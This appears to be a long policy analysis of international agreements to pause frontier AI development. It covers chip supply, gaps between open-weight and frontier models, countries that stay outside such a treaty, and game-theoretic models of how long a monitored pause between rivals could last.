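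### Four routes, and the doubts about them

The most important route is probably AI research done by AI, because it could speed up the others. A company's best model helps build a better one, which helps even more with the next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The loop could also make a small lead much more valuable. If progress became ten times faster for the leader, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

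The main doubt is that researchers, human or AI, have to test their ideas on computer chips, and factories can't increase the supply of chips as fast as AI could produce ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power. An outsider with few chips would therefore benefit least from automated research.

A country could also try to gain a decisive advantage through cyberattacks. In May 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded the earlier trends in cyber ability. But such models help defenders too. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. An attacker would need to find flaws that the defenders' own models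 had missed. The damage may not last long either. When Russian hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours.

AI could also design better weapons. For example, Anthropic expects that a government whose AI learned to control swarms of drones could deploy that ability in weeks. This is plausible for software that runs on drones an army already has. New hardware needs factories, materials and tests, and armed forces are slow to deploy weapons even when the design isn't new. The United States took almost five years after leaving the INF Treaty to send a single launcher system to Asia, and that system fired existing missiles. Research on electricity by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Katzke and Futerman, suggests that when a general technology spreads gradually, a country can stay competitive without being at the forefront.

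Undermining nuclear deterrence is the hardest route to a decisive advantage, because the attacker has to destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker with very good AI has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A single American submarine can carry 20 missiles with about 90 warheads, so few governments would accept a roughly 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives.

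This calculation assumes that each submarine survives or is destroyed independently of the others. A new sensor could expose all ten to attack at once, or a cyberattack could stop launch orders from reaching any of them. Nobody has shown that AI would make either possible, and a country that suspected such a breakthrough could change how it hides its submarines and sends its orders. But a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than today's experts at finding weaknesses, so the experts' failure to find one is only limited reassurance.

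### The gap at the end of 2026

An outsider starts from whatever models it can build, download or steal. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a proprietary one is available only through its developer's service. Researchers usually measure in months how far such models are behind the best ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public proprietary model first reached the scores of later open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the US government's AI testing centre CAISI (2026) and the research organisation Epoch AI have made similar comparisons.

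| Models | What the comparison covers | Time behind the best US or closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese), April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (both Chinese) | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
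| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight), 3 December 2026 | General ability | 177 days | Raschka |

China's best open-weight models have come close to the American frontier. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models on one coding test. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the United States led by six to twelve months. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one general index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

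The smallest figures probably understate the gap. Raschka points out that American companies may have had stronger models in private before they released them. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

The gap can also be larger in the skills that matter most for an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

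### Almost every leading chip comes from one company

Developers need chips to train and run AI models. Researchers often count these chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, Anthropic's head of national security told the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

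Ownership of AI computing capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. According to a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. An agreement without the United States would therefore leave most of the world's advanced AI capacity unrestricted. It is more useful to ask what China, North Korea, or a smaller country with many chips could do outside an agreement that the United States had joined.

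### China as the outsider

China could continue developing AI from close to the frontier if the United States stopped. It has several companies that can train near-frontier models, a large supply of engineers, and far more spare electricity than the United States. According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States did.

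China's weakness is chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at around 11 percent, measured by power use. That probably overstates its computing capacity, since Chinese chips tend to do less work for the same electricity. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China therefore still depends heavily on American-designed chips, and it gets some of them despite American export controls.

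A country outside the agreement could get chips by smuggling them. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 80,000 chips. Amodei said that smuggling could supply tens of thousands of chips but not a million, because purchases approaching $100 billion are hard to hide. He was speaking to Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

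Chinese companies can also rent American chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote use. Amodei worried less about renting because the owner can cut off access at once. The customer would still keep any model it had already trained.

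Anthropic and other American companies also accuse Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips, but it requires a better model to copy. If the United States stopped improving its models, Chinese developers would have to find the next improvements themselves.

Of the countries outside an agreement, China is the most likely to turn better AI into military power. Chhabra says China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. It could therefore build new weapons faster than most rivals. China would also have the best chance of building superintelligence first if the United States alone stopped trying to build it.

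### A smaller country with many chips

Several middle powers are planning data centres on a scale previously seen only in the United States and China. *Europe 2031* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. With projects in Canada and Brazil, the total is almost 24 gigawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the Emirati sites could power about 3.6 million H100s, equal to a fifth of the world total in the *AI Index*.

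These are announcements, and companies may never build some of the sites. The host country also might not control the chips, since American companies will own or operate many of them. A government could seize a data centre on its territory, but it would then need spare parts, software and people who know how to train a frontier model. An AI treaty that banned frontier research might make those people easier to recruit, because it would put many of the world's best AI researchers out of that work, and some might move to a country where it was still legal.

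Most of these countries also rely on the United States for security or trade, so treaty members could put pressure on them before they made much progress. A middle power would be much more dangerous if it already had a few million chips when the members stopped and the members were slow to act. The number of chips these countries have when an agreement begins therefore matters at least as much as what the agreement forbids later.

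### North Korea

A poor and isolated state can get a good model cheaply. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory. That would take about 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which cost roughly $600,000 in total. North Korea could afford this, since its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Anthropic notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the British and American tests despite its safeguards.

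North Korea could use such a model to steal more money and break into more companies. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Such attacks are a real danger, but they would not come close to giving North Korea a decisive advantage, because the agreement's members would have the same model or better ones and many more chips to run them on.

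Training is harder, but partly within reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so 1,000 of them, costing around $31 million, would need about four months. North Korea could probably smuggle in that many, and might eventually train a model that would have been impressive in early 2025.

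A frontier AI project would be harder for North Korea. A million H100s would cost about as much as its whole economy produces in a year and use roughly half its electricity. Its nuclear programme is a poor guide to what it could do in AI because, although it has its own uranium mines and built its own reactor, it can't make advanced chips. The inputs for AI would therefore be easier to deny it than those for nuclear weapons were, unless China or Russia chose to supply them.

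Theft could save North Korea the cost of training a model. Katzke and Futerman point out that perfect security is impossible, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If North Korea stole the parameters, or weights, of the best American model, it would immediately draw level with the United States, but not ahead. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to improve the model or run it on a much larger scale than its rivals, and either would require a great many chips. The exception would be if North Korea stole a superintelligence that members of the agreement had already built.

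### MIRI's "couple of years"

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt globally, they think the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". They say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. The two-year estimate therefore covers only the time another actor would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, which would not yet give it a decisive advantage.

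The estimate is plausible if companies elsewhere can keep buying chips, because they could then build on open-weight models and hire experienced people. It is much less plausible if the supply stops. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, and both depend on American technology. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they could probably persuade or force these few suppliers to stop selling to outsiders. An outsider would then have only the chips it already owned, and North Korea would need far longer than two years.

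This protection would weaken with time. In the interview with Schneider, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs a million chips today would need about 62,000 in two years and 1,000 in five. The *AI Index* describes a small open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its training data was carefully selected. Members would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. If the countries that do most of the research banned it, costs would presumably fall more slowly, but nobody knows by how much.

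MIRI's estimate is thus a good reason to control the chip supply from the start. It is a weaker reason for members to resume building frontier AI, since two years would usually be enough to notice a large project and act against it.

### Would racing protect the members?

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and conclude that a race to build it would then be self-defeating. One danger is that China might start a war by attacking American data centres if it believed that a project there would make its nuclear weapons useless. The United States could avoid this if Chinese spies were able to copy the project's results, but then it would gain no lead. It could also try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide.

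The next danger is losing control of the system. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that rivals had no time to respond, and that speed would also leave its developers little time to make it safe. A system able to defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

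Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. When only one state races, their printed payoff table gives the better result to the state that holds back, which contradicts their description, so the numbers here correct that. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

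That low threshold depends on the assumption that being left behind is hardly worse than an all-out race. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, because the winner would dominate the loser, a state should hold back only if it is at least 72 percent sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections need not be perfect, but if the winner would gain a decisive advantage, as they assume, inspections would probably have to be quite good.

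Their argument is about two great powers. Against weaker outsiders, racing has the further drawback of creating better models for them to steal. The inequality from the start shows how the choice depends on the outsider. In the example of an unlikely but ruinous weapon, where the holdout had a 5 percent chance of success, leaving the treaty gained 30 and cost 10. If racing also adds a chance of losing control, and that would be as bad as the holdout's success (a loss of 1,000), leaving is the worse choice when the added chance is more than 2 percent. If the outsider is a leading power with a 50 percent chance of success, the gain is 300, and the added chance would have to exceed 29 percent.

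These numbers are also invented, but the two cases do differ. Someone who thinks racing carries even a modest risk of catastrophe should not race against North Korea. Whether to race against China is a much closer question, and the answer depends on whether racing would prevent 60 percent more of the harm than the permitted responses would, as the example assumes. It might not, since China could also race, steal or attack.

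### The argument for keeping a democratic lead

Amodei draws almost the opposite conclusion from the danger of a close race. In the interview, he argued that if the United States and China were level, neither could slow down, whatever the risks. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front. Export controls are attractive on this view because they widen the lead by slowing China, so the United States doesn't have to speed up as much. Amodei admitted the approach might be futile.

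Anthropic's 2026 paper adds that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to automate repression, which today still needs many human enforcers. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling, remote use of chips and distillation. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI firms and would gain from such restrictions, but its argument should still be judged on its merits.

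A large lead may frighten China more than it persuades it. Katzke and Futerman think a rival is most likely to attack when it expects to lose. Anthropic reduces this danger somewhat by describing the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, but it still hopes for an "overwhelming" advantage by 2028. A government two years ahead also might not spend the time on safety. Companies in the leading country compete with each other too, though Amodei is right that one government can regulate them all, while no authority can regulate both China and the United States.

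Both sides could support similar controls on chips. A treaty could permit these controls, which would lower the chance that a country outside it succeeds. The two sides disagree over whether the leading democracies should keep building more powerful AI with those controls in place. Amodei said in early 2025 that the evidence of danger was not yet strong enough to make two superpowers give up the technology, and told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce stronger evidence.

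The plan also requires a lead that the United States does not now have. If the United States spent six months on safety while China continued at full speed, it would use up three-quarters of the eight-month gap CAISI measured in April 2026. Six months is also about twice the 93-day gap Raschka measured in December.

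## How long a country that pauses AI can let a rival advance

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI. That is twice as long as Scher and colleagues expect, and longer than the American lead, which the group puts at four to eight months. The group argues that much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms, and would slow once these stopped improving.

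Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, included this effect in a mathematical model in November 2026 to work out how long two rivals could keep up a pause. The answer matters to any country tempted to leave a treaty early, because the country can safely wait only if it could still respond in time.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

In Gan's model, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion, which covers everything it learns or copies from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower's catch-up time in months is

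T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead when it halts, and the follower has been advancing 16.6 units a month, 13.2 by diffusion and 3.4 by its own research. At that speed the follower would close the gap in six months, so the leader's raw lead is six months. But the follower slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less to copy. Six months after the halt, it has covered 69 units and is gaining only about 7.5 a month, so the last 31 units take another six months. A six-month lead therefore gives 12 months of catch-up time in this example, where δ is about 13 percent and u is 3.9.

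Gan's model assumes the 12 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it to the share of the follower's progress that diffusion would have to supply, which is about 80 percent for a six-month lead, 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly. If it were zero, catch-up would take exactly as long as the lead, and Scher and colleagues' six months would be about right.

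Governments can lengthen catch-up time, but not by much. In a fuller version of the model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, tighter security that halves diffusion raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises it to 13.5 months.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down keeps its lead permanently if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first. (In the model, finishing means building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.)

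In the example, the threshold is 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of the follower's earlier speed. A leader moving at half the follower's earlier speed would stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink towards 37 units. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months to less than seven, leaving the leader much less time to deal with a surprise.

The fuller model gives a similar result. At full speed, the leader spends half its computing power on making its models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.9 percent and stay ahead. If it cut the share to 0.5 percent and spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

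In the model, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one lowers the chance to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent after the leader's lone pause and 79 percent after the two-year joint pause.

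### An illustration: a third country two years behind

Gan models only a leader and a follower, but the same mathematics gives a rough idea of how long members of a joint pause could let an outsider advance. The calculations here are illustrations, not Gan's results.

Suppose the United States and China halt together, and a third country outside their agreement is 24 months behind and has been keeping pace with them. If all its progress comes from its own research, it reaches their level in 24 months. If 80 percent comes from diffusion, it needs about 48 months. This country must copy more slowly than Gan's follower, because a country that closed 13 percent of the gap every month and kept pace could never be more than about seven and a half months behind. To be 24 months behind with 80 percent of its progress coming from diffusion, it would have to close only 3.3 percent of the gap a month.

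The rival's chip supply makes a large difference. Another of Gan's formulas leaves out diffusion and assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The table applies this formula to a country 24 months behind and adds a case in which the members cut off its chip supply on the day they pause.

| Outsider's computing power, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time if it keeps growing | Catch-up time if it stops growing |
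|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 24 months | 52 months |
| One hundredth | 37 months | 130 months |

These times overstate how long the members would have, because a real outsider would also copy published research and open-weight models. Still, they suggest that Scher and colleagues' "couple of years" is near the short end of the range, and that cutting off chips would give the members far more time against a weak outsider than against China.

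A country outside the agreement starts catching up on the first day of the pause, since it never promised to stop. Members can hope to deter one another from cheating, but they must assume the outsider will keep advancing unless they persuade it to join or cut off what it needs to develop AI.

### What would keep two rivals in a pause

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to a joint pause if either could secretly resume development. Gan uses invented payoffs in which survival is worth 1 to each government and strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one resumes development and the other does not respond. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

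| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances while the other pauses | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, if both countries pause, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving and keeping its half of control. Each values survival at 1 and half of control at 2, so its expected value is 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting the 0.2 it loses by pausing. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer a joint pause.

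Monitoring can change this if it is good enough to deter cheating. If a country discovers a secret advance within the response window, while it can still act before losing its position, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the window reaches 32 percent. If the follower cheats, Gan takes the window to be the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. With a window of 12 months, inspectors need to find a violation at a rate of 0.032 a month, which means discovery takes 31 months on average.

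Both countries also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, that amount gives a discovery rate of at most 0.056 a month.

This standard of deterrence is low, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require a discovery rate of 0.19 a month even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. Both countries could also still end up racing in the game, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

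### Why the window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and use them to serve customers and do safety research. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power, so it catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
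|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so pausing becomes worse than racing when the window falls below 6.89 months, just after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the two countries sustain cooperation through month 31.8, while doubling it would keep them from ever agreeing to pause.

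If a country needs two months to restart after it discovers cheating, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9. A treaty's notice period adds to the delay if the country has to withdraw before it may restart. Inspections also have to detect violations sooner as the pause goes on. Discovering a violation after ten months would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the country that paused.

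The two countries can also extend the pause by doing the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. This makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting, so cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 is not a reliable forecast, because Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the dates are very sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. The rest of the model gives a race an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, far higher than the game does. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth less, and cooperation lasts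 only through month 0.1.

The dates also depend on the follower having much less computing power than the leader. If a follower six months behind had equal computing power and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any pause to start at the assumed cost of monitoring. A smaller lead has a similar effect. With the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December and the same mix of diffusion and research, catching up would take about six months, less than the 6.89 months needed. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement viable in both cases, at least at first.

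A more basic problem is that in Gan's own calibration, the leader still finishes first when a follower breaks out of the pause. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader waits for the full 36 months of the planned pause. The follower overtakes the halted leader, but then it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and finishes in month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack. Someone who thinks that only superintelligence would be decisive has less reason to fear a weak country that cheats on the pause, and even less reason to fear a weak country that never joined it.

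Adding an outsider to the game makes a pause harder to sustain. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the outsider's progress raises the chance of catastrophe during a joint pause from 10 to 15 percent and leaves the other risks unchanged. The last supportable month then falls from 18.9 to about 8, even though neither member has cheated. Because the pause is now worth less to both members, they will give up less for the inspections that deter cheating.

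Gan leaves out other factors that could make the dates earlier or later. Governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more reason to keep it, but false alarms could end it. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, but not the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn things that make a country easier to attack. Gan also treats the growth of computing power as given, although a treaty could limit it.

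### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would trace an estimated 98.5 percent of chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and those chips would move to sites that both sides audit. A secret project might use some of the rest. Plan A's team remains substantially uncertain about such projects, according to *additional research for plan a*.

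Gan's main example supports only pauses much shorter than five years, but it assumes that computing power quadruples every year. In Plan A, computing power grows only 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034. Cooperation in Gan's example fails once computing power has grown about ninefold. At 1.6 times a year, the middle of Plan A's range, that would take nearly five years, so a five-year pause might just be possible. This adjustment is very rough. Gan's countries pause at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but can't yet match top experts at everything. Plan A would also make all AI research public and let China narrow the gap in computing power, and Gan's results suggest that agreements between more equal rivals fail sooner.

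Five years is also longer than the 24 to 48 months in the illustration of a third country. Under the plan, two members would not be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group recommends a deal "between all major world powers". In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox write that the agreement would start with the United States and China and later include other countries with major AI programmes or a role in the chip supply.

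*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought's critique of the plan, examines what would happen if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes that a tenfold increase in computing power speeds up research only about threefold, but even then AI would advance faster after a late breach than after an early one.

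The AI Futures Project proposes to address this danger by letting the United States and China each destroy the other's computing power. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, within American reach, and its chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States.

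Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a breach or destroying the data centres might take days, by which time the cheat could have finished or copied its models elsewhere. Even with enough time, a government might not order the attack. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own, along with much of its economy. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff would here stop each side from enforcing the agreement.

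A third power would make the agreement harder to enforce. If Europe reached the frontier, the United States could presumably reach some of its data centres and China could reach others. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breach, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

Forethought leans towards freezing chip and data centre construction at first, while slowly improving software. That would remove the cause of Gan's shrinking window. But software leaks more easily than hardware, so this approach could do more to help secret projects and presumably countries outside the agreement.

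### When a sudden breach would be decisive

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine whether special hardware could make an agreement more stable. Manufacturers would seal an extra processor in with each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had computed, or block computations that break agreed rules.

Their model also has two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing a race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. Let W be the value of winning, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first to defect wins if it does not. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

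W × (1 − D) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, defecting is worthwhile only for a country with more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If defection is detected quickly, Aarne and Petrie expect the first defector's chance to be not much above 50 percent, because the other side would immediately resume development too. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent. They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 and winning still worth 1.5, the threshold would fall from 74 to 61 percent, so the agreement is less secure than their main example suggests.

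Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would usually be more stable if chips only reported violations than if they enforced the rules. If a country found a way to disable enforcement on its own chips, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and it could build up a lead while they looked for a way to lift the restrictions. If the chips only reported violations, the rivals could respond at once.

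Enforcement would be better than responding after a breach if even a brief breach could give a country a decisive advantage, because even an immediate response would then come too late. If verification were almost instant, the country would have to gain that advantage within perhaps a few hours. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible. Forethought estimates that it could become much more plausible by 2040 if the countries in a pause kept adding computing power.

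The hardware could also restrain countries outside an agreement. If every country able to make advanced AI chips took part, an outsider could buy only chips with the extra processor inside. If those chips enforced the rules, they would do so even if their owner had not accepted the treaty. The outsider could still use older chips, or try to disable the new ones.

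## How draft AI treaties deal with countries that stay outside

Chips that enforce a treaty's rules would restrain a country outside the treaty only if it had to buy new chips. A treaty also has to deal with a country that already owns chips, turns inspectors away and offers jobs to members' scientists. The fullest plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A week later, MIRI published a post answering the objection that countries outside the coalition could build superintelligence themselves.

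### How an outsider could undo a halt

If one country outside the treaty built superintelligence, it would defeat the purpose of every member's restraint. But an outsider could also damage the agreement without coming close to building it. It could host research that members have banned at home, and a member's government might secretly move a project there. Even the suspicion of this would make members trust each other less.

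A country outside the treaty could also hire researchers away from member countries, and it might not need many. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They cite the head of one Amazon lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with the computing budget for a frontier model.

Those researchers could look for better algorithms, which need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, slightly slower than the fall in costs that Amodei estimates. MIRI argues in its post that a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That is plausible for new discoveries, but reproducing abilities that other AI systems already have may be much easier. MIRI suggested in a December 2025 analysis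 that the computation needed to catch up might fall 60-fold a year.

The commercial damage could start sooner. Firms outside the agreement would have no inspections to pay for, so they could undercut firms inside it. The prospect of being undercut would lead firms to lobby their governments not to join. Firms already outside would also lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits from more powerful AI while the whole world shared the risk. Members would also have to pay to monitor every country that stayed out. MIRI expects this cost to deter small countries most from joining, especially early on, when there are few members to share it.

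Any of these could lead a member to defect. A member that discovered an advanced project abroad and doubted that anyone could stop it might leave the treaty and race to build advanced AI itself.

### Training limits that bind only members

The draft's main rule limits the computation that members may use to train a model:

- Below 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOP), anyone may train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the project in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
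- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. A country outside the agreement could download the best open-weight model and legally train it much further than any member could.

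Members have only a modest duty to act against development in non-party states. Article I requires each member to assist "reasonable measures" against it, or at least not impede them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that members need not themselves enforce the ban against outsiders. Article X encourages but does not require them to help detect dangerous projects abroad. A small member could therefore stay out of any confrontation, which makes joining easier but leaves most of the work to the United States and China.

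### Denying chips to outsiders

Under Article VI, the coalition's technical body is presumed to approve sales of AI chips between members, while sales of chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders face "a presumption of denial". The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts trade with non-parties, but chips are harder to replace than most chemicals because so few companies can make them. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so MIRI expects an outsider's useful stock to shrink.

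Article VI goes further than the post suggests. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the main chips in practically every modern phone and laptop. The draft does not specify how freely the body should grant permission. A strict policy would put heavy pressure on an outsider, but it would hurt the country's hospitals and schools as well as its AI companies.

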